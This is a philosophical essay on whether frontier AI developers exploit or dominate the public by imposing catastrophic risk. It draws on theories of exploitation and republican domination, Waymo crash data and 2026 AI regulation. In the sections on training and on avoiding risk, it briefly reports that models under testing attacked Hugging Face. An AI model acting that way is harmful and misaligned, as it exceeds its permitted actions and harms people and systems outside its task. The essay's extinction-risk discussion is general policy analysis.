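Suppose a factory owner would like to pay her workers $6 an hour, but her rivals all pay $3 and she would go out of business if she raised wages. Her good intentions don't raise her workers' pay, and she still lives off their work. It seems more natural to say that she exploits them reluctantly than that she doesn't exploit them. Vrousalis's point that someone can be forced to exploit leads to the same conclusion. The pressure on her is a reason to blame her less and to look for a remedy that binds her rivals too, such as a minimum wage.

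Developers have a weaker excuse than she does. In the table, a developer that slows down alone still gets 5, so it loses most of its profits but doesn't go bankrupt. A company that chose to enter the race knowing what it was like also can't complain about the pressure the way a worker born into poverty can. Most importantly, each developer adds to the pressure on the others, since each goes fast because the others do.

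The excuse is better if slowing down would let a more careless rival take the lead. This might justify a careful developer's speed, but it wouldn't justify keeping all of the proceeds or turning down an agreement under which everyone slows down.

### Pure, avoidable or deliberate

McKeown does not classify the AI race, but under her definitions it fairly clearly isn't a pure structural injustice, because people can foresee the danger. Researchers inside the companies have published estimates of it.

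A developer might point out that climate change is also foreseeable, yet McKeown considers it a possible case of pure injustice because stopping it might require replacing an economic system that depends on growth, which no company or state can do alone. So whether a problem can be fixed seems to matter more to her than whether it can be foreseen. If one developer can't end the race, perhaps that is enough to make the injustice pure.

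This argument works for a developer acting alone, but not for developers and governments acting together. They would have to restrain a handful of companies, a much smaller job than replacing capitalism. In the table, a binding agreement to go slowly would leave neither developer worse off. Real developers would disagree about who should slow down first, and foreign rivals might not sign. Arms control is hard in the same way, but states have sometimes managed it. The race therefore looks avoidable. On McKeown's view, developers would then be morally responsible to the extent that they could help to end it and don't.

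Calling the injustice deliberate would require more than showing that it was avoidable. A clothing company wants its workers' wages to stay low, whereas developers gain from the public's lack of a veto but not from the danger itself. A developer that lobbied against giving the public any say would be deliberately maintaining that lack of power. So the danger could be an avoidable injustice while the public's lack of power over it is a deliberate one. Developers may differ on this, and one that campaigned for binding limits on everybody, itself included, would have a good answer to the charge.

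### The benchmark race

Branford and Kraft apply both Young and McKeown to a narrower competition among AI companies, over benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule, and public leaderboards rank AI systems by their scores. High scores bring citations, customers and investment, so researchers everywhere work on raising them. Branford and Kraft argue that this exploits researchers at smaller institutions, who put their effort into a contest whose terms they can't effectively challenge. Well-funded companies have great influence over which tests count, and they have the computing power and products to turn everyone's improvements into money.

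Branford and Kraft respond to the objection that anyone can publish a benchmark. They say that few benchmarks become standard, and that the most popular ones increasingly come from rich institutions. They also describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test made by Epoch AI, and how the two companies kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the test.

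Branford and Kraft consider benchmarking an avoidable injustice. Nobody designed the whole system and most researchers mean well, but the harms are now foreseeable and the leading companies have the power to change the system. This classification is convincing if the harms are real injustices. The charge of exploitation is weaker, since a researcher with a salary and some choice of topics is much better off than Young's overworked wife. Branford and Kraft also don't estimate how much value passes from smaller labs to large companies, so it is hard to distinguish an exploitative transfer from the ordinary way science builds on other people's work.

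Branford and Kraft complain that the people who build AI systems largely decide how to evaluate them. The public and regulators rely on benchmarks to judge whether a system is safe, and European law requires tests of accuracy, robustness and security for high-risk systems. Branford and Kraft don't pursue the point, but their argument implies that a person exposed to a risk depends on the developer both for protection from it and for most of what she knows about how large it is.

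### Can a structure exploit anyone?

Exploitation requires somebody to benefit, and a social structure can't benefit from anything. A critic can therefore say that structures create vulnerability, but that only people or companies exploit it. Zoning laws, for example, may make housing scarce and leave tenants desperate, but landlords collect the rent. On this view, "structural exploitation" is a confusing name for many ordinary acts of exploitation that have a common cause.

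Young and McKeown have a good reply. They claim that one group gains from another and that the structure explains how, not that the structure itself gains. Still, the group may include people who have done very little. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies benefits from the risk to everyone else, but it would be odd to call her an exploiter. Wollner's idea of a group that exploits without being an agent may help, since a charge against a group needn't apply to each of its members. According to Ferguson and Vrousalis's *Exploitation and the social economy* (2019), Wollner thinks his account makes it easier to assign responsibility properly and to find remedies. The critic will want to know who then has to act, and McKeown's test of who has the power to change things is more helpful for answering that.

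Structural theorists can also point to cases that a search for individual exploiters would miss. If a thousand employers compete and all pay the going wage, none of them has underpaid by the standard of the market. Any unfairness is in the rules and the distribution of property that set that wage. In *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation*, Gray (2020) goes further. He argues that, at least for employment, theories about individual transactions share commitments that are inconsistent with taking exploitation seriously as a moral wrong, and he sketches a structural theory to replace them.

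### Trading within unjust structures

*Structural Exploitation* (2011), by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that unjust background institutions should matter "fairly little" to whether sweatshops are exploitative. Sweatshop workers often earn more than they could elsewhere, and the companies that hire them usually didn't cause their poverty. Zwolinski doesn't think background injustice typically gives those companies any special responsibility or fault.

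Zwolinski illustrates the difficulty with an analogy he credits to Wertheimer. A pimp forces a woman into prostitution. If nobody ever hired prostitutes, he would have had no reason to coerce her, so each customer seems partly responsible. But now that he has coerced her, she may want customers, because he will treat her worse if she has none, so refusing to deal with her may only hurt her. Zwolinski also notes, against Young, that taking part in an unjust structure is different from being able to change it. A junior clerk at a multinational takes part but can't change anything, while a rich politician in another country might be able to change a structure she has no part in.

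The philosopher Erik Malmqvist replies that people who take advantage of injustice become complicit in reproducing it. The worker may consent to a deal and benefit from it, but the deal also helps to keep in place the conditions that made her accept so little. Malmqvist thinks this strengthens the case for outsiders to interfere, which is normally weak when both sides agree. The strength of this reply depends on whether a particular deal does keep the injustice going. One shopper buying a T-shirt probably makes no difference, but a developer that speeds up gives its few rivals an immediate reason to do the same.

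*Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) makes the related argument that applied philosophers have often defined exploitation so narrowly, as a feature of single transactions, that structural injustice becomes irrelevant to explaining why exploitation is wrong. The paper works towards an account of systemic exploitation instead. Zwolinski, who doubts that the company is at fault, could answer that a wider definition doesn't show that it is.

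Wenner and Gray (2026) raise a harder problem for him in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, arguing that he and many of his opponents treat background conditions as fixed and then ask what a company should do "in the meantime". But large companies help to shape those conditions, which Wenner and Gray call "stage setting". When China proposed a new labour contract law, American business groups warned that it would be too expensive and would damage foreign investment, and the final version gave workers less protection. The tow-truck driver who finds Joe in the snow didn't cause the storm, so theories built on such cases leave out something that multinationals do all the time.

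Their simplest example is a man who steals something his victim needs and then sells her more of it at the normal market price. She is better off buying it, and the price would be fair from any other seller, but he owes her more than a fair price. Developers resemble the thief more than the tow-truck driver, because they create the danger themselves.

The equal division in the worked case partly avoids this criticism, because 10 of the 30 compensates for the danger the developer creates. But Wenner and Gray are also concerned with what powerful companies do with their profits, since money from one round of deals can buy influence over the terms of the next. A developer could pay everyone 30 this year and spend part of the 20 it keeps on persuading legislators to let it decide again next year.

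## Whether exposing people to risk can dominate and exploit them

Most of the people who would receive the 30 have never worked for a developer, and many have never bought anything from one. Philosophers built their theories of exploitation around employers, landlords and shopkeepers, who deal with the people they exploit. To apply the domination account to people who only bear a risk, one has to show that imposing a risk on people can dominate them, and that the developer gains from that domination rather than just making money at the same time.

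### Power to interfere at will

Vrousalis bases domination on disrespect or, in later work, on getting people to act because of one's power. Philosophers in the republican tradition base it on unchecked power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that someone dominates you in a choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will, even if they never do. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her say what she likes. She still depends on the employer's will, because she can speak only as long as the employer allows it. Republicans say the same of a slave with a kind master.

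Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Making an option more likely to turn out badly is one way of replacing it, so exposing someone to risk can count as interference. If a man could once walk safely to the shops but now faces a real chance of being run over on the way, someone has replaced his option with a worse one.

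A risk of extinction fits this definition slightly awkwardly. A fine for jaywalking makes crossing the road less attractive than staying put, but extinction is equally likely whether or not people cross. A critic could therefore say that the risk doesn't interfere with any choice. But a mugger's gun also affects every option at once. As Gädeke (2020) explains in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, the gun turns each thing the victim could do into that thing *if the mugger allows it*. It would be very odd to conclude that the mugger hasn't interfered with the victim's choices.

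On Pettit's view, dominators must know about their power, but the people they dominate need not. A developer could therefore dominate a farmer who has never heard of AI. It couldn't if it had no idea its systems were dangerous, but developers' own researchers publish estimates of the danger. Pettit also thinks domination is most clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. A risk of death threatens all of these. On his view, people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

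Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious complaint is about being placed beneath another person, which he calls subordination. Kolodny thinks subordination can arise only between individual people in a genuine relationship. If so, a company can't subordinate anyone, and a farmer who has no relationship with its executives can't complain that they have subordinated him. Pettit's theory is therefore much more useful to the people exposed to AI risk.

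### The Arizona tests and the office cleaners

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use Pettit's idea to explain why imposing a risk can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. One of the two news stories they begin with is from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father complained that the testers said the cars needed real-world experience, "but I do not want to be their real-world mistake." His mother objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part.

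In March 2020, janitors complained that contractors had sent them to clean Amazon offices in San Francisco without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the rooms, though Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. Ms Carrion, who faced a similar situation at Citigroup, said she would have stayed away if she had known.

The boy was unhurt and Carrion didn't catch the virus, but most people would still think both had been wronged. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the companies dominated them by imposing risks at will and with impunity. A company acts at will if it can impose a risk whenever it likes, without independent justification. It acts with impunity if it faces no significant penalty and doesn't have to explain itself to anyone. Self-driving car companies had moved tests from states such as California to Arizona to avoid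 stricter rules, and Arizona didn't require them to consult residents.

Dominating risks typically have three features:

- **Power difference.** Carrion couldn't expose her employers to the virus without putting her job at risk.
- **Dependency.** People can't escape the risk without a heavy cost. A swimming coach exposes a learner to some danger too, but she can easily find another coach.
- **Arbitrariness.** The people who bear the risk don't control how others use the power to impose it. This is a matter of degree, and depends on how important the affected options are and how well any safeguards work.

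The first feature is less essential than it seems. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that two drunk drivers can dominate each other, since each has power over the other's life. They also mention larger companies, including gas companies whose drilling exposed people in Oklahoma and the Dutch province of Groningen to earthquakes.

They don't discuss companies that build the most capable AI systems, but the first two features clearly apply. A woman in Jakarta has no comparable power over a developer. Someone in Groningen could sell their home and move, perhaps at a loss, but the woman in Jakarta can't escape a risk of extinction by moving. Whether the third feature applies depends on how far laws and institutions restrain developers.

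Gädeke would object to the example of the drunk drivers, because she thinks that power which comes from a lucky opportunity isn't domination. If the capacity to shoot people were enough, a mugger would dominate everyone within range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominated only the person he points the gun at, domination would be the same as interference. Gädeke concludes that domination requires social rules or norms that reliably give some people power over others, as the law once gave husbands power over their wives. But Pettit is willing to say that muggers dominate their victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) lists a related question among the main disputes about domination, namely whether having power is enough to dominate someone or whether the power has to be exercised or abused.

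Gädeke's restriction on what counts as domination does little to help developers, because their power continues from one model to the next and rests on property law and on governments that let them train what they like. Gädeke might not call it domination if a thief stole a dangerous model and threatened the world with it, but the thief would be much more like a mugger than a developer is.

Another objection is that employers already dominate their workers, so Carrion's exposure to the virus may have been just another example of that domination and added nothing to it. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination comes in degrees and can spread. An employer who controlled Carrion's hours and then also controlled whether she stayed healthy would dominate her more than before. The objection is even weaker for the residents of Chandler, who didn't work for Google. Like many people exposed to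 AI risk, they weren't already dominated by the company that put them at risk.

The account also leaves some people out. Pettit's theory concerns relations between adults, so it doesn't easily explain what is wrong with smoking in a small flat with one's children, or playing Russian roulette with a sleeping man's dog. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this and suggest that different risks may be wrong for different reasons. That is sensible, but many of the people exposed to AI risk are children, so their complaint needs some other basis, such as a duty of care.

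### Whether drivers dominate pedestrians

Every driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking them, and so, to a lesser degree, does someone who throws a frisbee in a park. If imposing risks on people without their consent is enough to dominate them, almost everyone routinely dominates strangers.

Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that ordinary driving may involve some domination, but that this is only pro tanto wrong and the benefits of driving often outweigh it. They don't think the benefits outweighed it in Chandler or in the offices. But they also write that a risk which establishes a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible regardless of any benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that benefits can outweigh domination. Developers could also use the reply to argue that cures for cancer outweigh the domination in their case.

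A better reply is that ordinary drivers don't dominate anyone very much. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit says that a dominator can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger", but a driver who runs someone over can lose her licence or go to prison. Pettit also points out that people can't all be free to drive on whichever side of the road they like. The rules of the road make driving a liberty that everyone can exercise at once. Pedestrians are often drivers themselves, and in a democracy they have some say over the rules even if they never drive.

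In a country where the police never enforced the traffic laws, this defence would fail, and drivers would dominate pedestrians. That seems like the right result. The lack of individual consent can't distinguish developers from drivers, since neither asks each person for permission. If developers had to follow effective rules that the people exposed to the risk helped to make, they would be much more like drivers.

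The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a single condition for exposing someone to a risk: the exposure must be part of a shared practice of risk-taking from which she benefits overall. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the practice must not involve domination. In the worked case, a system of projects that each paid people 30 for an expected loss of 10 would meet Hansson's condition, but it would fail Maheshwari and Nyholm's if the developer decided everything alone.

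### When the new technology is safer

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now has a lot of evidence about whether the residents of Chandler were right to be afraid. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 92 million in and around Phoenix, where Chandler is a suburb. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93.

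This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data. Waymo adjusts the human figure for injuries that nobody reports to the police, and leaves out freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report.

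If these figures are right, the father in Chandler would be safer if Waymo's cars replaced the human drivers on his street. Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad. A Waymo car that replaces a human-driven one lowers that likelihood, so on balance it doesn't impose a risk on him. A car that makes an extra trip adds a little risk. But if Waymo drove every mile at its current crash rate, traffic would have to grow more than fivefold to produce as many injury crashes as before.

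The father could still object to the 2018 tests, since nobody had this record then. His family bore part of the risk of testing whether the cars were safe. The good result doesn't show that the company had a right to find out that way, any more than a successful operation shows that a surgeon had a right to try it without asking the patient.

The father might also object to the company's power. Pettit thinks interference can make someone less free even if he welcomes it. Rewards don't normally do this, because people can turn them down, but Pettit thinks an offer nobody can reject reduces freedom in the same way as a penalty. Safer traffic is a benefit that the father can't refuse. The company could also make the cars more dangerous with its next software update. Waymo judges beforehand, under its own safety framework, whether a new version is safe enough, and doesn't rely on the crash figures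 to decide. If nobody could overrule the company, people on the street would depend on its judgement and goodwill, even if both were excellent.

Regulators in California can overrule Waymo. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the company's cars from freeways from November 11. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. The ban doesn't contradict the company's safety figures, which exclude freeways. But it shows that a company with a good safety record on city streets can still be subject to an effective check, whereas Google had far more freedom in Arizona in 2018. The safety of a technology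 is therefore a separate question from how far its owner dominates people.

The complaint about domination can still hold even if the technology makes people safer, but it may not carry much weight. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. Someone who would accept all of those crashes to avoid depending on Waymo would value freedom from domination extremely highly. It seems much more reasonable to keep the cars and put a check on the company.

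If AI developers are right that they also make people safer, by getting ahead of more careless rivals, they deserve some of the credit Waymo does. But Waymo can count its crashes over hundreds of millions of miles and compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. No AI developer can build a record of how often its systems cause extinction, so the people exposed to that risk have to take much more on trust.

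### What developers get from the people they expose

Someone can dominate people without exploiting them. A drunk driver may dominate the pedestrians he endangers, but he gains nothing from them. On Vrousalis's general definition, exploiters must get a net benefit *from the people* whose vulnerability they use. On his narrower economic definition, they must take those people's labour or what it produces. The cleaning contractors plausibly meet both definitions, because they got the janitors' labour by using the janitors' ignorance and need for work.

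Neither Vrousalis nor Maheshwari and Nyholm ask what AI developers get from the people they expose to risk. There are at least five possibilities:

| What the developer gets | Who provides it | A net benefit from them? | Their labour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured risk-bearing | Everyone exposed | Doubtful | No |
| Lessons from public use | People affected by a test or release | Yes | Usually not |
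| Writing and other data | People whose work is in the training data | Yes | Arguably |
| Paid data work | People who label data and rate answers | Yes | Yes |
| Custom | Paying customers | Yes | Only indirectly |

These answers cover only the benefit. A developer would also have to get it by using people's vulnerability, which is harder to show.

A developer saves money if it can expose people to risk without insuring them against it. In the worked case, full cover would cost at least the expected loss of 10 per person. (No insurer could cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one.) The developer avoids this cost if it pays people nothing, but not if it pays them 12 or 30, so sharing the benefits would remove this particular gain.

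It is also doubtful that avoiding a cost counts as benefiting from someone. Vrousalis distinguishes using a person's vulnerability to get richer from using it to stay as well off as one would otherwise have been, and thinks only the first can be exploitation. If there were nobody to endanger, the developer wouldn't need insurance. Compared with that case, a developer that leaves people uninsured only keeps what it would have had without them.

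The tests in Chandler are a better example of a company benefiting from the people it puts at risk. An empty town would have been much less useful to Google, because the cars had to learn to deal with real pedestrians. The residents were helping with the company's research whether they liked it or not, although walking down the street isn't labour. AI developers similarly learn from how their released systems fail, including when the victims never chose to use them. For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the developer may learn how to prevent similar frauds. This doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

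Writing is a clearer benefit, since developers couldn't build their systems without it. Whether they take the writers' labour is less clear. Suppose an author spends 2,000 hours on a book and a developer copies it into its training data. The developer gets the use of her work and gives her nothing back, which looks like the one-way flow of labour in Vrousalis's economic definition. But she still has the book and can still sell it, unlike a miner whose employer takes the coal. Someone who borrows the book from a library also benefits from her work without paying her. People who answer strangers' questions on a forum give their work away, though presumably they didn't expect a trillion-dollar company to use it. Whatever the answer in these cases, some people exposed to the risk, such as a farmer who has never been online, contribute no writing.

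Paid data work fits the economic definition best. Vrousalis later estimated that $70 buys an hour of average American labour. At that rate, someone paid $7 an hour to label images would get back about six minutes of labour for each hour she worked. But few of the people exposed to the risk do this work, and a badly paid worker would have the same complaint even if AI were perfectly safe.

Customers benefit developers by paying them. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, or about 3.4 hours of average labour by the same estimate. If the developer and its suppliers put less labour than that into serving the customer, she gives more labour than she receives. That isn't enough to show that the developer exploits her, because she can cancel and may value the service at far more than $20 a month.

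### Profiting from people and profiting while endangering them

A developer could accept everything in the table and still deny that it exploits anyone by imposing a risk. Imagine a baker who sells a woman bread every morning and then drives his van too fast past her house. He profits from her and endangers her, but he doesn't profit *by* endangering her, because she would buy the bread anyway. Similarly, a subscriber would pay for a chatbot even if there were no chance that its maker would kill her, and a developer can copy an author's book whether or not its systems are dangerous.

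This is a good objection, and Roemer's theory can help make it more precise. One of his conditions for A to exploit B, which Vrousalis quotes, is that A would be worse off if B left with only what B already owns. Roemer had property in mind, but we can apply the same condition to risk. Suppose that everyone who doesn't work for a developer, give it data or buy from it moved to another planet, beyond the reach of any catastrophe. The developer would no longer owe them 30 each and could keep the whole 50. It would be better off without them, whereas a rescuer who finds B in a pit can make money only if B is there.

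A critic of developers might reply with the example of a factory that dumps its waste into a river above a village. The factory would lose nothing if the villagers left, yet it seems natural to say that its owners are getting rich at the villagers' expense. On this view, one should compare the factory's profits with what they would be if the villagers could refuse the pollution, not if the villagers weren't there.

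That comparison, like the best version of the vulnerability account, depends on people having no veto. A developer that pays an exposed person 30 without asking her keeps up to 20 that she might otherwise have held out for, even though it would prefer that she didn't exist.

As with the airport and its neighbours, this view has the problem of making exploitation very common. A haulage company that saves money by skipping brake inspections gains from pedestrians being unable to stop it. Most people would call the company reckless and greedy, but saying that it exploits every pedestrian its lorries pass would be an exaggeration. Anyone who says that AI developers exploit the people they expose to risk has to explain why the two cases differ, or accept that the haulage company is an exploiter too.

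Vrousalis's later theory treats exploitation as a dividend of servitude, which makes the charge even harder to support. A developer doesn't need the farmer to do anything and can ignore him completely. That may be just as insulting, but it is hard to see how he serves the developer. To say that the developer exploits him, one has to combine Pettit's republican definition of domination with Vrousalis's idea that exploitation is a gain from domination. The combination is coherent, but Vrousalis rejected the republican definition in 2013, partly because he knew of no satisfactory account of what makes power arbitrary.

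In some cases a developer would profit from the danger itself. Suppose a developer released a model that helped criminals break into computers, then sold the victims a better model to keep the criminals out. The customers would be paying because of a danger the developer had helped to create, like people who pay a gangster for protection. This would be a much clearer case of exploitation than the baker and his van, even if the developer charged a reasonable price and hadn't planned it.

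The farmer, by contrast, buys no protection, and the developer would lose nothing if he disappeared. Unless gaining from his inability to refuse is enough to count as exploitation, he has a stronger case that the developer dominates him than that it exploits him. On Pettit's view, he can show that he is dominated without showing that anyone makes money out of him.

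## How far developers' power over the exposed is unchecked

To make that complaint, the farmer has to show that nobody effectively checks the developer's power over him. This is largely a question of fact, and during 2026 the facts changed every few weeks. Pettit doesn't discuss AI developers, but his idea of a power to interfere at will suggests four tests:

1. Do developers decide alone how much risk to impose?
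2. Do they answer for bad decisions?
3. Can the exposed avoid the risk?
4. Can the exposed contest the risk or stop it?

A developer's power can be checked in some decisions but not others. A bus company, for example, may choose its routes alone and still face ruin if it neglects the brakes. A developer may also dominate some people more than others.

### Whether developers decide alone

Until June 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting them to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of classified government testing before release. The scheme was voluntary, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.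 According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days for testing, because he thought it would stifle innovation.

Ten days later the government went much further. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban covered even the company's own foreign employees and lasted about three weeks (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

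OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a story reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate. No statute obliged OpenAI to wait, but what had just happened to Anthropic gave it a reason to.

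American developers no longer have full control over releases, but they have much more control over training. OpenAI needed no licence to begin training its more powerful model in August. That decision may matter more than the release date to people worried about superintelligence, because a dangerous system can do harm before it goes on sale, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did while they were still being tested.

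Congress could take some of these decisions out of developers' hands, but it hasn't. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. All three were still proposals in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would demand:

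| Bill | Who would test models | Main demand on developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, even for models in internal use, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government sets them |

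The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government a say over training. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Anthropic's shareholders mostly can't restrain it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's October filing to go public creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders own through a holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so they could outvote a critic who bought every share on offer. They keep this control until the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

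This arrangement may be good for safety. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) noted that Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Impatient shareholders could push it to cut corners. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less reason to put profit first. But the people exposed to the risk don't choose the trustees and can't remove them, so to a republican they still seem largely subject to the founder's will, even if the founder listens to conscientious trustees.

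### Whether they answer for bad decisions

It would be wrong to say that developers act with complete impunity. By late 2026 three governments had put legal duties on companies that build the most capable models:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines available against these companies since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
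| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and leave whistleblowers alone | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

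The fines vary in how much they would hurt. For a company worth $2 trillion, a $1 million fine is like a 50-cent fine for a millionaire. The European fine would be much harder to ignore, since a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the EU's AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. This is true of the Act's text, but the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control over AI among the risks that companies should assess. Companies don't have to sign the code, though signing is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

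American regulators have also begun to use older powers. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An investigation isn't a penalty, and consumer protection law has limits when most of the people at risk aren't consumers of the product. Still, having to hand over records of accidents is some check on a company's power.

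The White House has asked for less. In September it announced an accord with six companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with developers over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) lists the commitments and deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By the end of the year, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January they will set minimum internal standards, and will aim to have an independent board committee review whether they comply.

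The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and each company will hire its own auditor. Companies also hire the accountants who audit their accounts, but those accountants follow standards that their clients didn't write, and can lose their licences for ignoring them. Without such standards, an AI auditor could be either rigorous or lenient.

Even severe penalties work only if someone survives to impose them, and nobody will if an AI system kills everyone. Developers would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but drunk drivers have the same reason and still take the risk. Accountability for the worst outcome therefore has to work beforehand, by punishing near misses and broken safety promises. The laws in California and New York do some of this, but a large developer can easily afford the fines.

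### Whether the exposed can avoid the risk

People can avoid some risks from AI by not using it. Someone who never asks a chatbot for medical advice won't follow bad advice from one. But people can't avoid other risks this way. Hugging Face was attacked by another company's models, and people who don't use AI are still exposed to the risk that it causes human extinction.

Hamilton (2025) raises a similar problem about social media and online advertising. *Digital Domination* argues that the companies behind them already dominate people, because they can shape what people do and think without having to answer for it. One example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that advertisements on a shared device will spoil the surprise. No company has interfered with him yet, but he has changed his behaviour to suit the companies' algorithms, like a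 slave who flatters a master to avoid trouble.

Hamilton thinks companies also dominate whole political communities. When Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, the victims had no authority over the executives who decided what to leave up. When a man in the United States built a chatbot to run for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access. The decision may have been sensible, but it meant a private company had removed a potential candidate from a ballot.

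Hamilton gives two answers to the objection that users can leave. First, leaving can be extremely hard, since a person who wanted to keep all personal data from Google would have to give up most of the internet, and perhaps a job. Second, people who leave still live under the politicians and laws that other users choose. This second answer applies even better to catastrophic AI risk than to social media, because even a farmer who has never been online is exposed to that risk.

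Hamilton's case is weaker on how much power the companies have. Hamilton concedes that recent research dispels some fears about social media making people more extreme, but thinks this doesn't matter, because a power can dominate people even if nobody uses it. That is true if the power exists, but if an algorithm can't change many minds, the company may have less power than Hamilton supposes. Developers who believe that their own systems could kill everyone can't defend themselves by saying they have little power.

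Being unable to escape a risk isn't enough to show domination. People can't escape living under some state's laws either, but republican theorists think citizens can avoid being dominated by a state if they share control over it. Someone who can't escape a risk therefore has more reason to want a say in it.

### Whether the exposed can contest or stop it

Surveys suggest that many people want more control than they have. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 55 percent wanted more control over AI in their own lives. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured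 fast development without regulation. The institute's wording may have nudged people towards its own view, but Hashim and colleagues noted that Transformer's poll in late 2026 also found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

Outside America the evidence is similar but vaguer. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study, and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. Respondents could say they favoured regulation without giving anything up, and they would surely disagree about what it should forbid. The researchers did not ask them whether they would forgo a cure for cancer to avoid a 1 percent chance of extinction.

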